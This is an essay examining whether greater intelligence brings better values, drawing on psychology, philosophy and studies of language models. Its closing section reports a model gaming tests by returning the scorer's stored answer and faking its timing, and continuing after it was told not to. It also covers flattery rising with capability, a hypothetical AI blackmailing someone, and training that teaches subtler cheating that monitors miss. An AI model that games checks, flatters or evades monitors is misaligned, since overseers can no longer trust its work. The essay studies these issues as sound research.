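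| Trait | Correlation with intelligence | Share above average on the trait, among the more intelligent half | Share above average on the trait, among the less intelligent half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy overall | −0.07 | 48% | 52% |
| Emotional traits, such as callousness and lack of remorse | −0.16 | 45% | 55% |
| Interpersonal traits, such as superficial charm and manipulation | 0.14 | 54% | 46% |

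The emotional traits matter most here, because they concern whether a person cares about others. On this evidence, intelligent people are a little less callous, but 45% of the more intelligent half are still more callous than average. Intelligent people may also be slightly more charming and manipulative.

The results varied far more from study to study than chance would explain, so these averages may not hold for every group. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, another meta-analysis, found no relationship between intelligence and the interpersonal traits. Its figure for psychopathy overall was almost the same, at −0.075, from 152 results covering 34,253 people. It also found no significant relationship between intelligence and either narcissism or Machiavellianism, a cold and calculating readiness to manipulate others.

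That paper also found a stronger correlation, −0.32, when its author pooled the original scores of 966 people from seven studies. By the same formula, about 40% of the more intelligent half would be above average in psychopathy, compared with 60% of the less intelligent half. The author suggests that each study may have covered too narrow a range of people to reveal the full relationship. But pooling can also exaggerate a relationship. If one prison's inmates were both less intelligent and more psychopathic than another's, combining the two groups would produce a correlation even if there were none within either prison. The author puts more trust in the larger analysis.

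An earlier review, *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad–Intelligence Connection*, found no consistent relationship between intelligence and the Dark Triad traits in 48 samples, though it left out prisoners, psychiatric patients and children. It supported neither the "evil genius" hypothesis, that highly intelligent people tend to be exploitative, nor the idea that less intelligent people manipulate others to make up for their disadvantages.

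Psychopathic people also seem to know roughly what everyone else knows about right and wrong. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 23 results from 4,376 people and found only a small, though statistically significant, relationship between psychopathy and unusual moral judgement. Psychopathic people may have learned which answers others expect, but even that would require some moral understanding. The finding suggests that real people, like the imaginary amoralist, can understand morality without caring about others.

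Some philosophers draw the opposite lesson from psychopaths. Dung reports that Peter Railton cites their cognitive deficits as evidence that intelligence and moral thinking are connected. The deficits may be real, but with correlations this weak, they can't lower general intelligence much.

### Crime

The evidence linking intelligence to better conduct is stronger for crime. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues describe a robust finding that less intelligent adolescents commit more offences. They also cite studies in which less intelligent offenders had longer criminal careers and less intelligent prisoners were more often violent. In a 2016 meta-analysis they cite, higher intelligence protected people against offending. In their own analysis, intelligence correlated at −0.13 with antisocial personality disorder, a diagnosis that covers persistent disregard for the rights of others, and at −0.11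 with conduct disorder, a similar diagnosis in children and teenagers.

Intelligent people can be more law-abiding without having better goals. Suppose two men want money and don't care how they get it. One can earn a good salary and sees that he would probably be caught if he robbed a shop. The other has no qualifications and doesn't think about being caught. Only the second man robs the shop. Intelligent offenders may also be better at avoiding arrest, which would make intelligent people look more law-abiding than they are.

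The results for the different parts of psychopathy partly fit this explanation. Intelligence had a correlation of −0.09 with the part covering impulsive and antisocial behaviour, and almost none with the interpersonal and emotional traits combined. But it did correlate with the emotional traits on their own, so better planning is probably not the whole explanation.

Distinguishing good goals from good planning is crucial for predicting what a machine would do. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would also obey the law, but only for as long as the police could stop it from breaking the law.

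### Ethics professors

If careful thought about morality improved conduct, ethics professors should behave unusually well. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014) compared 198 ethics professors with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. They looked at eight matters, including voting, keeping in touch with one's mother, eating meat, donating blood and organs, giving to charity and answering students' emails.

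The contrast between opinion and behavior is clearest for eating meat. Schwitzgebel (2012) reports that 60% of the ethicists said it was morally bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 45% of the other philosophers and 19% of the other professors. When he and Rust asked whether they had eaten meat at their previous evening meal, the groups did not differ to a statistically significant degree. A comparison of groups this size could easily miss a difference of five percentage points, but could hardly miss one of 41, the gap in opinion between the ethicists and the professors outside philosophy.

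*The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, a draft by Schwitzgebel and Rust (2011), reports that the ethicists did not behave significantly better than both of the other groups on any of the matters. Of the three groups, the ethicists acted most consistently with their stated views on voting, but least consistently on giving to charity.

People may not report their own behaviour honestly or remember it correctly, so the researchers also observed some of it directly. They sent the professors three emails that looked like queries from students. Ethicists answered about as often as the other professors. Professors who said it was wrong to ignore such emails were not significantly more likely to reply.

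Schwitzgebel and Rust review their own work in *The Behavior of Ethicists* and conclude that ethicists' conduct is on average indistinguishable from that of other professors. They note that they had led every quantitative study published on the question until then, so it would be reassuring to see independent researchers get the same result.

These studies test whether knowledge of ethics and practice in moral reasoning make a difference, not whether intelligence does, since the other professors were presumably just as clever. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason*, Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013) say that their results challenge the view that explicit reasoning has substantial power over moral behaviour. The challenge is not conclusive, because people who feel tempted to behave badly might be drawn to ethics, and might have behaved worse without it. Some ethicists may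 also have changed what they think about meat by reasoning about it, even if they didn't change what they ate.

An ethicist who condemns meat and then orders a steak is also more like the gambler than the beer-mat collector. She falls short of a standard she accepts, or cares less about it than about eating meat, so she doesn't show that people keep absurd goals after reflection. But the argument that a superintelligence would discover ethics and then behave well works only if moral conclusions control behaviour, and they seem to have little extra effect on the behaviour of ethicists, who spend the most time reaching them.

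### Do people revise their final goals?

Müller and Cannon think human beings are evidence for their side of the dispute, because we sometimes reflect on our goals, revise them and act accordingly. We often do so when two goals conflict and we have to decide which matters more. They add that philosophers usually hold people responsible for their actions only if those people can respond to reasons, including moral ones. People can even contemplate a complete change in what they value, and Müller and Cannon cite a philosophical discussion of becoming a vampire as an example.

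All this is compatible with the argument from human folly, which is that some people keep absurd goals. Müller and Cannon say that some people revise their goals. Both can be true even of the same person, who might give up one absurd goal and adopt another. To show that intelligence leads to sensible goals, Müller and Cannon would need evidence that reflection usually improves final goals, and that it does so more reliably in more intelligent people. None of the studies of psychopathy, crime or ethics professors measured this. Reflection can also make goals worse. Some of the Nuremberg defendants presumably came to their cause as adults, after thinking about politics at length.

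Whether people revise their *final* goals depends on what those goals are. If final goals are basic drives such as hunger, as Dung suggests, someone who gives up law for medicine has only found a different way to satisfy the same drives.

This reply to Müller and Cannon makes it harder to use human beings as examples of absurd goals. If final goals are basic drives, then collecting beer mats is not a final goal either, but just the collector's way of getting pleasure, comfort or company. People would never revise their final goals, but they would also never have absurd ones, except perhaps for a few whose drives had gone badly wrong. To be consistent, someone who counts the collector's passion as a final goal should also count the lawyer's ambition as one, and accept that she gave up a final goal.

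Häggström thinks that people change their aims because they don't clearly know what they want, and that this makes them easy targets for social and cultural influences. If so, much of what looks like reflection may be the effect of those influences. A man who joins a religious community because his friends have joined may sincerely say that he decided by thinking it through.

It is hard to test whether a person has changed a goal or discovered one. Suppose that, after some reflection, a banker leaves her job to look after her father. She might say that she has stopped caring about money, or that she has realised she always cared more about him. Either way, she behaves the same, and reflection has led her to do something kinder. The difference matters for machines, however. If reflection mainly helps people discover what they already care about, it can bring out concern for others only in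 an agent that already has some. It would not do so in a paperclip maximiser, which cares only about paperclips.

### From people to machines

The human examples show that general intelligence doesn't by itself prevent ruthlessness, since Göring was capable, sane and ruthless. Anyone who expects machines to be different has to identify something Göring lacked that would keep them from being ruthless. It might be much higher intelligence, or a better way of forming goals than a human upbringing. The examples don't prove that a paperclip maximiser is possible, because nobody has found a person whose only concern is a single simple goal.

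Most intelligent people are reasonably decent, but this is weaker evidence about how intelligent machines would behave. Most people of average intelligence are reasonably decent too. Humans evolved in groups, spend years depending on adults, and can feel pain and affection. Any of these could explain their decency, and a machine could be intelligent without them.

The weak correlations don't settle the matter either, because the studies compare only humans. Every intelligent person needs oxygen, so comparing more and less intelligent people would never reveal that need. Similarly, if human intelligence could develop only in someone who cared about at least a few things, such as safety and company, everyone in the studies would care about them, and their test scores wouldn't reveal the connection.

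Nor is it possible to work out what a superintelligence would be like by extending the human trend. Take the correlation of −0.16 between intelligence and the callous traits. Psychologists measure such trends in standard deviations, a unit of spread that equals 15 points on most IQ scales. Each extra standard deviation of intelligence goes with 0.16 of a standard deviation less callousness. For the average person to become two standard deviations less callous, which would make them kinder than about 98% of people today, intelligence would have to rise by:

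2 ÷ 0.16 = 12.5 standard deviations, or 12.5 × 15 ≈ 188 IQ points

That means an IQ of about 288, which no test can measure. The trend might continue that far, stop just above the human range or reverse. Even if it continued, it would describe only an average, and individuals would differ almost as widely as they do now.

People with terrible goals also face limits that a superintelligence might not. Göring needed many thousands of people to carry out his orders, and countries with similarly clever leaders eventually defeated him. So even if bad goals were no more common among machines than among people, human history would be a poor guide to the damage one machine with bad goals could do.

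## Does becoming intelligent require acquiring sensible values?

Evidence from humans does not settle whether a mind could become intelligent without caring about many things. If no mind could, a paperclip maximiser might be conceivable but impossible to produce.

### Attaching any goal to a mind

Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a restricted version of the orthogonality thesis. He says the thesis is false if taken literally, because of exceptions like those Bostrom allowed, such as unmanageably complex goals and the goal of becoming less intelligent. He sets such goals aside and argues in three steps that a highly intelligent agent could have almost any other goal.

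He begins with AIXI, a mathematical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing what it observes, gives shorter programs more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No agent scores higher on the universal intelligence measure that Hutter later published with Legg. The reward can be for anything measurable, so AIXI would pursue paperclips as expertly as cures for diseases.

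AIXI could never exist, because it would need unlimited computing power. Armstrong therefore imagines a similar agent whose task is to design a machine that could exist in the real world and would pursue the same goal. Anyone who denies the orthogonality thesis has to say that for some goals even this designer would fail, and so would a human society with a million years, huge resources and a strong reason to try.

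This makes the denial sound extravagant, but a designer looking for the machine that makes the most paperclips might find one that doesn't want only paperclips. If single-minded machines cope badly with the real world, the designer would do better to build one that has many concerns and happens to be an excellent manufacturer. We can't learn from AIXI whether single-minded machines cope badly, because its unlimited computing power lets it consider everything, which a real machine can't do.

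The same goes for human society. If a powerful being threatened to destroy humanity unless we made paperclips, we would surely make them to save our families. Society would then be working to make paperclips even though no one in it had that as a final goal.

In the second step, Armstrong supposes that humans can build AI with human abilities, and asks which goals it could have. Some designs keep the goal in a separate component, which the designers could easily replace. For other designs, he points to the enormous range of human goals, including those of religious saints, serial killers and "instinctive accountants". He argues that if a person has had a goal, we could probably build a machine with a similar one.

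Armstrong then extends the range by observing that people will do almost anything with a gun to their head. Designers could put the threatened agent and the gunman into one machine. The gunman could be a very simple program that counts paperclips and erases the rest of the machine if there are too few. The threatened agent, whose only goal is to survive, would make paperclips as well as it could. But it would also have a reason to disarm the gunman, and it would be the more intelligent of the two. Armstrong expects that a humanlike agent in this position would soon adopt paperclip-making as its own goal, as some hostages come to side with their captors, which is possible but is a guess about psychology.

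The third step concerns superintelligence that humans build directly, or indirectly through other machines. Armstrong distinguishes two claims his opponents might make. "Incompleteness" is the claim that there are large categories of goals that no superintelligence built this way could have. "Convergence" is the claim that all of them would end up with one of a few goals. He finds convergence very unlikely, because it implies that designers would fail to give a machine the goal they wanted even if they knew about the danger and did everything they could to avoid it. He admits that incompleteness is more plausible.

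His best argument involves an Oracle, a superintelligence that only answers questions accurately. Suppose a machine with human abilities wants paperclips. It could ask the Oracle what each of its plans would lead to and choose the one that would produce the most paperclips. Together, the machine and the Oracle would be a superintelligent paperclip maximiser. Anyone who denies that this is possible has to claim that an Oracle can't be built, even though any superintelligence must be able to predict the results of its own actions.

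This is persuasive because predictions made for one purpose can usually serve another. The same weather forecast is useful to a farmer and to an invading general. An Oracle might still need some sense of what matters, so that it mentions a coming flood and leaves out the position of every leaf. But if it learned this from people, it could use that knowledge to help someone with terrible aims.

Armstrong says his arguments make it more plausible, but don't prove, that we could build a superintelligence with almost any goal. He says designers will probably aim for a narrow range of goals, so for them the thesis is mainly a warning not to assume that a system will have good goals because it is intelligent.

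### Rewarding almost anything

Dung looks for evidence in how developers train machines. In reinforcement learning, a system tries various actions, receives a number as a reward, and adjusts itself to get higher rewards. Developers can choose almost any reward, and the system becomes good at earning it. If they choose carelessly, it can become just as good at something pointless. Some systems that play video games have learned to collect points indefinitely by moving in circles instead of playing the game as intended.

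Dung also says that a critic of the orthogonality thesis would have to show that an agent needs particular final goals to have or learn certain abilities. The ability to reflect on goals doesn't meet this test, because an agent could have that ability whatever its goals were.

The evidence from games also has limits. Dung uses "goal" loosely to mean a pattern in what a system does, and in that sense the reward seems to determine the goal. But a system might learn to pursue something that only accompanied the reward during training, like the agent that collected keys and neglected the chests. This would make it harder to choose a machine's goal, but the accidental goal need not be sensible. More importantly, these systems are good only at games, while a superintelligence would have to be good at nearly everything.

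### Learning about people

Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, suggests that moral sensitivity and general intelligence may have a common root. Designers could remove an ethics component they had added to a finished intelligence without affecting anything else, but if the two developed together, removing one might seriously damage the other.

His main evidence is how children learn. The people who look after an infant matter more to her than anything else, so she has to learn to predict them. By nine months, infants can infer other people's goals from their actions. They gradually learn that other people may have different desires and beliefs from their own. The ability to see a situation from someone else's point of view improves a child's predictions, and she also needs it for moral judgement.

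Infants also have to trust people before they have evidence that people deserve it, because an infant who trusted nobody would never get the evidence. In their second year, toddlers try to help a stranger who is struggling with a task, without being encouraged or promised a reward. Railton says two-year-olds are reportedly about as good as chimpanzees of the same age at solving problems alone. Children then pull far ahead by working together and learning from others through language. By three or four, they object to rules they consider harmful or unfair, even when the rules come from someone in authority.

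Railton adds that, according to brain scans, moral judgement seems to rely on a network that people also use to remember events, imagine the future and work out what others are thinking. He thinks it is much too early for a definite picture, but the overlap is what one would expect if people learned ethics with the same general abilities they use to learn other things.

He defines ethical sensitivity as the capacity to "detect and respond appropriately to" ethically relevant features. His evidence about prediction supports only the detecting part. Like the gauge machine at the dam, a system could understand people and use that understanding against them. His evidence about trust and cooperation is more relevant to responding appropriately, since toddlers do help others. But their helpfulness may depend on a human upbringing and evolutionary history. A machine that learned from a library could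 benefit from centuries of human cooperation without ever having to cooperate itself.

Railton anticipates something like this objection. He accepts that manipulative people can be intelligent and successful, but says exploiting a community of people who share knowledge is different from building one. In experiments where players decide whether to trust each other with money, manipulative people are more likely to choose the purely selfish strategy, and no known human community mostly plays that way. A machine that had to create new knowledge with others might therefore need to be trustworthy.

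That would depend on who the others were. A thousand copies of a paperclip maximiser would all want the same thing, so they could share everything they learned without caring about anybody else. Railton's example is a community of self-driving cars that pool their driving data, and cars could do that without concern for pedestrians. A machine that needed human partners would have a reason to treat them well for as long as it needed them. As Dung observes, Railton is arguing about what happens by default, and he allows that someone could build a superintelligence without morality.

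### Finding what is relevant

Francis Heylighen, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, makes a bolder argument in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. He thinks an agent with a single overriding goal would be helpless in the real world because of the frame problem, the problem of how to pick out what is relevant without examining every possibility. He illustrates it with chess. A player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 60 turns, so the number of possible games is roughly:

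30^60 ≈ 4 × 10^88

That is more than the number of particles in the universe. Language allows even more possibilities. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000^500, or 10^2000, possible 500-word answers. In the world of people and objects, there is no limit to what could happen next.

According to Heylighen, animals cope because they have many built-in values that direct their attention. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. Vision picks out dangers and opportunities and largely ignores the background. An agent that cared only about paperclips would have to check everything for its possible effect on them. To remove all obstacles, it would have to prepare for hurricanes, rust, termites, nesting birds and endless other problems. Each precaution would also affect the others. For example, replacing wood with metal to stop termites would lead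 to more rust. He concludes that scenarios in which such a machine exterminates humanity are "astronomically implausible".

The frame problem is real, but the chess example also shows how a single-minded agent can deal with it. Chess programs beat every human player without examining every possible game. A simple program might look two moves ahead, at about 30 × 30 = 900 positions, and estimate how promising each one is. Heylighen defines values as systematic preferences, so these estimates count as values, but there is nothing humane about them. In one variant of chess, the first player to lose all their pieces wins, and a program can learn which positions are promising in that game in the same way.

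He knows about such shortcuts, but objects that most of them work for only one type of problem, and that a more general method needs to estimate progress in a way that depends on the situation. So an agent in the open world would need to learn very many preferences. A paperclip maximiser could have all of them as instrumental goals. It might prefer cheap steel, reliable electricity and neighbours who don't complain, because these usually lead to more paperclips.

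The argument from an endless list of obstacles would also imply that people can't run factories. A human manager can't list everything that might go wrong either, but she deals with problems such as termites when she finds them. A dangerous machine would need better plans than the people trying to stop it, not the best possible plan.

Heylighen also points out that an animal's values often conflict, which makes it adaptable. An animal may approach food until a twig cracks and fear takes over. This is a good reason to expect a real machine to have several goals rather than one, but none of them has to be human welfare. Heylighen himself says that natural selection promotes selfishness, and he attributes wars and coups to the drive for dominance.

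### The paperclip factory

Heylighen therefore needs a separate reason to expect *humane* values, and he finds it in language models. They avoid the frame problem by learning from human writing which words plausibly come next. If the text so far is "Killing innocent people is", a model will probably continue with "morally wrong" and almost certainly not with "OK". He argues that the values of human authors are built into what the model learns as plausible, so the model can't separate its knowledge from those values.

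He then imagines asking an extremely intelligent language model to design a system that maximises paperclip production. It would go about this in the following way:

1. The request leads it to what it knows about materials, machinery and manufacturing.
2. It puts this together into a coherent plan.
3. It considers new molecular techniques for making cheap, strong materials, and some of these could in principle turn living tissue into paperclips.
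4. At no point does it suggest using human bodies, because nothing in human common sense or values makes this a plausible next step.

Heylighen says the probability of such a suggestion is zero. A language model gives every possible continuation some probability, so this isn't strictly true, but the probability may well be small enough to ignore. He is surely right that the model would normally suggest wire suppliers and bending machines.

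But the filter in this example is plausibility, and plausible plans can be cruel. A plausible design for a large factory might take its cooling water from a river that a village depends on. Heylighen thinks it highly unlikely that the training texts would include criminal plans, but human writing includes many crime novels, court records and histories of conquest. Plausibility also depends on the preceding text, so a murder plot is a plausible continuation of a request that reads like the opening of a thriller.

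Heylighen himself gives an example of this kind, in which an AI helping a user who is about to lose his job looks for incriminating information to blackmail the user's boss. Heylighen thinks developers can prevent this with guardrails, meaning training that teaches a model to reject unethical actions. That may work, but then the guardrails would be protecting the boss, because the AI's ability to find what is relevant would have led it to blackmail.

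The example also concerns a model that only continues text plausibly. Developers could then reward it for the number of paperclips its plans produce. It would still know what was relevant to running a factory, but the reward would favour whichever plans made the most paperclips. Heylighen advises against this kind of training because it makes a system less flexible and encourages it to exploit loopholes. He also accepts that AI systems able to copy themselves, with variations, might evolve values that conflict with ours. So even on his account, an intelligent system could lack human values. Machines acquire those values from a particular way of being built, which developers could change.

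### Values that change with intelligence

Many positions lie between the claim that intelligence is compatible with any goal and the claim that intelligence brings humane values. Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* distinguishes the ordinary thesis from a strong form, which adds that creating an intelligent agent with a particular goal involves no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself.

In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor rejects the strong form of the orthogonality thesis and has doubts about the ordinary form. She also rejects the opposite view, that agents' final goals converge as their intelligence increases. She argues that agents don't divide neatly into beliefs that improve with intelligence and values that stay the same. She thinks greater intelligence changes an agent's values, but agents that start with different values can still end up with different ones.

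One of her arguments is that agents with little intelligence tend to have inconsistent preferences, because being consistent about a complicated world takes too much computation. Very intelligent agents tend to become more consistent, partly because others could exploit their inconsistencies. Some combinations of intelligence and values are therefore more natural than others.

Another argument is that the same behaviour can come from different combinations of beliefs and values. Suppose Anna thinks there is a 25% chance of rain. She rates getting wet as 8 points of inconvenience and carrying an umbrella as 1 point in any weather. Ben thinks the chance is 40%, but he minds everything that happens in the rain half as much as Anna does. Given these numbers, both would choose to carry an umbrella.

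Anna without an umbrella: 0.25 × −8 = −2

Anna with an umbrella: −1

Ben without an umbrella: 0.4 × −4 = −1.6

Ben with an umbrella: 0.4 × −0.5 + 0.6 × −1 = −0.8

Ben's totals are exactly 0.8 times Anna's, so he always makes the same choice as she does. An observer can't tell from their choices how much they differ in what they believe and how much in what they want. Taylor argues that since beliefs change as an agent becomes more intelligent, values are unlikely to be completely independent of intelligence. She considers this argument weaker than her one about consistency. It is most convincing for beliefs that nobody can test, but weather records could show that Ben's forecasts were too high, and he could correct them without caring any more or less about getting wet.

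Taylor's argument about concepts applies to paperclips. People express what they want in terms of how they understand the world, and a more intelligent agent understands it differently. The concept of a paperclip is natural for a mind like ours, but might be awkward for a mind that thought in terms of fundamental physics. Taylor knows of no satisfactory way to translate old values into new concepts. This might make a superintelligence less likely to want paperclips. But a new theory doesn't always change an old desire; chemists who learn that water is H₂O still drink it. And if a new theory did change the desire for paperclips, the new desire might be even stranger.

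Taylor's very rough guess is that intelligence and values are "3 degrees off", or almost aligned, though she says it is unclear what question this answers. She does not conclude that a superintelligence would be good. In a comment on the essay, Wei Dai argued that giving machines the right values would be as important as ever if superintelligences could still end up with different values and only some of those were acceptable to us.

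### The cost of being able to pursue any goal

In *Orthogonality is expensive*, Beren Millidge makes an argument about efficiency. He accepts for the sake of discussion that designers could build a machine for any goal, and asks whether one machine could switch between arbitrary goals while running. It could if it had three separate components: a model of the world, a reward that ranks outcomes, and a planner that uses both. Replacing the reward would give the machine a new goal, much as a driver enters a new destination into a navigation system.

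Planning everything from scratch takes an enormous amount of computation, so developers often train systems to act well for one reward without much planning. Such a system is like a driver who knows the way to the depot by heart but has never seen a map. It runs quickly and needs little computation, but what it has learned may be useless for any other goal. It may not even have learned facts that were irrelevant to its reward. Millidge expects real systems, like human brains, to fall between these extremes.

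On this view, intelligence and goals are hard to separate in many real machines, but nothing ensures that the goals are good. If a machine's habits and knowledge have developed around making paperclips, it may be harder to give it a better goal later. A commenter on the essay notes that systems trained on human text are a partial exception, because they can pursue any goal that a human might plausibly have. Many of those goals are bad, however.

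### Competition between minds

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* expects intelligence and goals to be entangled in a particular direction, with competition favouring agents that value intelligence for its own sake. The essay describes intelligence as fitness across environments, whereas a claw is useful only in some. It argues that a paperclip maximiser's goal would put it at a lasting disadvantage. The maximiser would have to keep translating "paperclip" into new terms as its understanding of physics changed, and resist changes to itself that would make it more adaptable, while competing with agents that had to do neither.

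The essay infers, partly from human history, that goals become broader as intelligence grows. Our ancestors wanted to explore the next valley and gain status, and these drives have led to rockets, abstract mathematics and people who ruin their lives over chess. Goals do seem to broaden this way in people, but people have many drives that can combine and conflict. A machine with a single precise goal might not develop the same way.

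How much the price matters depends on its size and on who starts first. Suppose the translation reduces a paperclip maximiser's growth from 10% to 9.9% a year, and that it begins with twice the resources of a rival that values intelligence. The rival catches up after *n* years, where:

(1.100 ÷ 1.099)^n = 2, so n ≈ 760

In that time the paperclip maximiser could have eliminated the rival. The essay calls this danger the real crux. It answers that a machine that had defeated everyone would still have to repair itself, control its descendants and watch for threats, so it would always need intelligence. But a paperclip maximiser could keep improving its intelligence for all these purposes and still value it only as a means.

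A commenter also objects that ants have been very successful by adapting to their surroundings, and that huge numbers of simple, fast-changing machines might similarly defeat a few brilliant ones. The essay's author replies that ants don't compete with us for control of the future, and that if they did, we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. That is reasonable for ants, but machines can copy themselves and borrow useful features from one another much faster than insects evolve.

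Even if the essay is right, people would be no safer, because a machine that wanted ever more intelligence could use the same steel, land and energy to build computers.

### Can any reward produce broad ability?

Dung leaves open whether developers could use almost any reward to train an AI to solve a wide range of complex real-world tasks. If they can't, only some rewards can produce that ability, which indirectly limits the goals an AI with it could have. The table shows what to expect under each answer.

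| Answer | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Almost any goal will do | Systems trained equally hard on very different rewards become about equally capable across many real tasks | Certain kinds of reward repeatedly fail to produce broad ability, however the training is arranged |
| Ethical sensitivity and general intelligence share a root | Removing a system's concern for others makes it much worse at tasks such as science and engineering | Its other abilities survive intact |
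| Broad ability requires many values, including humane ones | Systems without humane values fail outside narrow settings, even if they have many other values | A system with many values, none of them humane, copes well with the open world for years |
| Values change with intelligence but don't converge | More capable versions of a system have different values, which still depend on where the system started | Values stay fixed, or all systems end up with the same ones |
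| Competition favours valuing intelligence for its own sake | Agents that value it in this way regularly outlast those that use it only as a means | A machine with a narrow goal secures lasting control before competition can affect it |

Dung notes that a reward must not be too rare, and a failed experiment that ignores this could easily mislead. Suppose a machine has to make 20 correct choices in a row, each from ten options, before it produces its first paperclip. If it chooses at random, its chance of success is 1 in 10^20, so it will probably never receive a reward or learn anything. That wouldn't show that intelligence is incompatible with wanting paperclips, because a machine rewarded only for finishing a hospital would fail in the same way. A fair comparison would have to give both machines equally frequent signs of progress.

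The result could also depend on when the reward is introduced. A language model acquires most of its knowledge before reinforcement learning begins. Suppose a machine trained from scratch on an absurd or cruel reward learned nothing useful, but a language model could learn to pursue the same reward and remain just as capable. Intelligence would then have depended on values at first, because the model learned from people who had them, but the model could later lose those values and remain intelligent.

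## What do present AI systems show?

Researchers can put a language model in the same tempting situation many times, read the reasoning it writes before it acts, and retrain it to see what changes, none of which they can do with a person. Such experiments help them find out whether machines learn more about ethics and common sense as they become more capable, whether they act on what they know, and whether training can change what they pursue while leaving their abilities intact.

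### What models know

AI systems seem to learn about ethics and common sense along with everything else. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) collected the results of 26 chat models on twelve ordinary tests of subjects such as logic, medicine, mathematics and everyday common sense. A single ability score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results, so models that were good at mathematics were usually good at common sense too.

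The researchers then compared this score with results on ETHICS, a test of whether a model recognises the moral considerations in everyday situations. The models' rankings on the two had a correlation of 0.82, where 1 would mean identical rankings. With five models, the correlation would be 0.8 if the only differences between the rankings were that first and second place were swapped, and fourth and fifth place were swapped. The mathematics scores of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, are about as closely related.

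Part of this correlation is unsurprising, because the largest models in the comparison were more than a hundred times the size of the smallest, and a model too weak to follow a question will fail tests of both ethics and geometry. The correlation might be much lower among models that can all understand the questions.

More recent models have made the easy questions less informative. GPT-4 had already earned full marks for common sense, including everyday moral judgements, under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that models can say which kinds of behaviour are undesirable and explain why. Pinker, Brooks and Mitchell expected common sense to come with intelligence, and for language models they have been largely right. Hard moral questions are difficult to use in tests because thoughtful people don't agree on the answers.

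Ren and colleagues also examined tests of what models do. In the table, a positive correlation means that more capable models did better, and a negative one means they did worse.

| Test | What a good result means | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| MT-Bench | Another model, standing in for human judges, rates its answers highly | 0.79 |
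| Chatbot Arena | Users prefer its answers to those of an anonymous rival | 0.62 |
| MACHIAVELLI | It does little harm and seeks little power in text adventure games | About −0.5 |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the answer the user favours | −0.67 |

The MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena results are encouraging for anyone who wants machines to do what people ask, though people also like answers simply because they are competent. The last two results are less encouraging. Models that knew more about ethics were more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. They also behaved somewhat worse in the games, although most models' scores were close together.

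A model that understands people better may be better at flattery, because it has to work out someone's preferred answer before it can repeat it. Companies may also encourage flattery by training models on users' ratings. Those ratings can't be the whole explanation, because Ren and colleagues found nearly the same correlation in models before they had any chat training.

These models are now old and small, and the paper warns against assuming that scores on tests of knowledge always rise with ability or that scores on tests of behaviour never do. More recently, *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that larger models were more opposed to gaining power by force, at least when asked to choose between descriptions of possible futures. It is unclear whether the larger models would also behave better, because a model can reject coercion in a questionnaire and still use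 it in a game.

### Cheating on purpose

Reward hacking could once be explained by a system's failure to understand what people wanted. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, mentions a program that exploited the scoring of the boat-racing game CoastRunners without understanding what the objects in the game represented or how people meant it to play.

Ignorance of the user's intention doesn't explain what METR saw in o3, a model that OpenAI released in 2025. One of the programming and AI research tasks METR gave o3 was to write a program that did a certain calculation very fast. Instead of doing the calculation, o3's program found and returned the answer that the scoring system had already worked out. It also interfered with the timing, so that it appeared to take almost no time. METR then asked o3 ten times whether its plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered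 no every time.

This is close to the case of the machine that knows what the dam's operator wants and jams the water gauge anyway because it doesn't care. But on some tasks, o3 reliably said that its trick was what the user wanted, so it didn't always cheat knowingly. It also didn't try to hide the cheating, which it described in its notes on the code.

How often o3 cheated depended heavily on the task. On one large set of tasks, METR detected cheating in only 0.7% of runs. On another set, it was more than 43 times as common:

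0.7% × 43 ≈ 30%

On one task in that set, o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that the model was more inclined to cheat on these tasks because it could read the whole scoring program, which made the program easier to exploit and may have prompted the model to try. The tasks' difficulty might also have contributed. METR thinks it may have missed many cases of cheating, so the true rates could be higher.

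To test whether o3 was treating the tasks as puzzles in which any trick is fair, METR added different instructions to one task and ran it 20 times with each. Telling o3 to solve the task in the intended way, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. This counts against that explanation, because a player who has been told not to use a trick can't think the rules allow it. When METR said that the results would help scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs. This is weaker evidence, since METR expected o3 to recognize that the story was contrived.

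METR also gave its tasks to human experts, who earned more money for better scores, and knows of only one who cheated the way o3 did. A few people cheated in simpler ways, such as starting the clock late, and METR admits that more of them might have tried something clever if those ways hadn't been available. Still, both the people and o3 could tell what the tasks were for, so a difference in understanding is unlikely to explain why o3 cheated so much more.

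Training is a better explanation. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earns a high reward, and cheating often does. METR points out that its tests look more like the exercises developers use to teach models to get high scores than the conversations they use to teach models to follow instructions. A model might learn to respect people's wishes in conversation but to maximize its score in anything that resembles a test. If so, more varied training in following instructions might be enough to stop the cheating, as METR accepts.

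It is partly reassuring that the models cheat so openly. Brooks predicted that machines would misbehave clumsily long before they could do it well, and METR describes most of what it saw as easy to spot and fairly harmless. But if developers penalise a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, they discourage cheating while also rewarding any that the monitor misses. OpenAI has found that such training can lead models to cheat in subtler ways. METR therefore advises developers to fix the flaw in the scoring rather than punish the model, and to look harder for subtle cheating if obvious cheating disappears.

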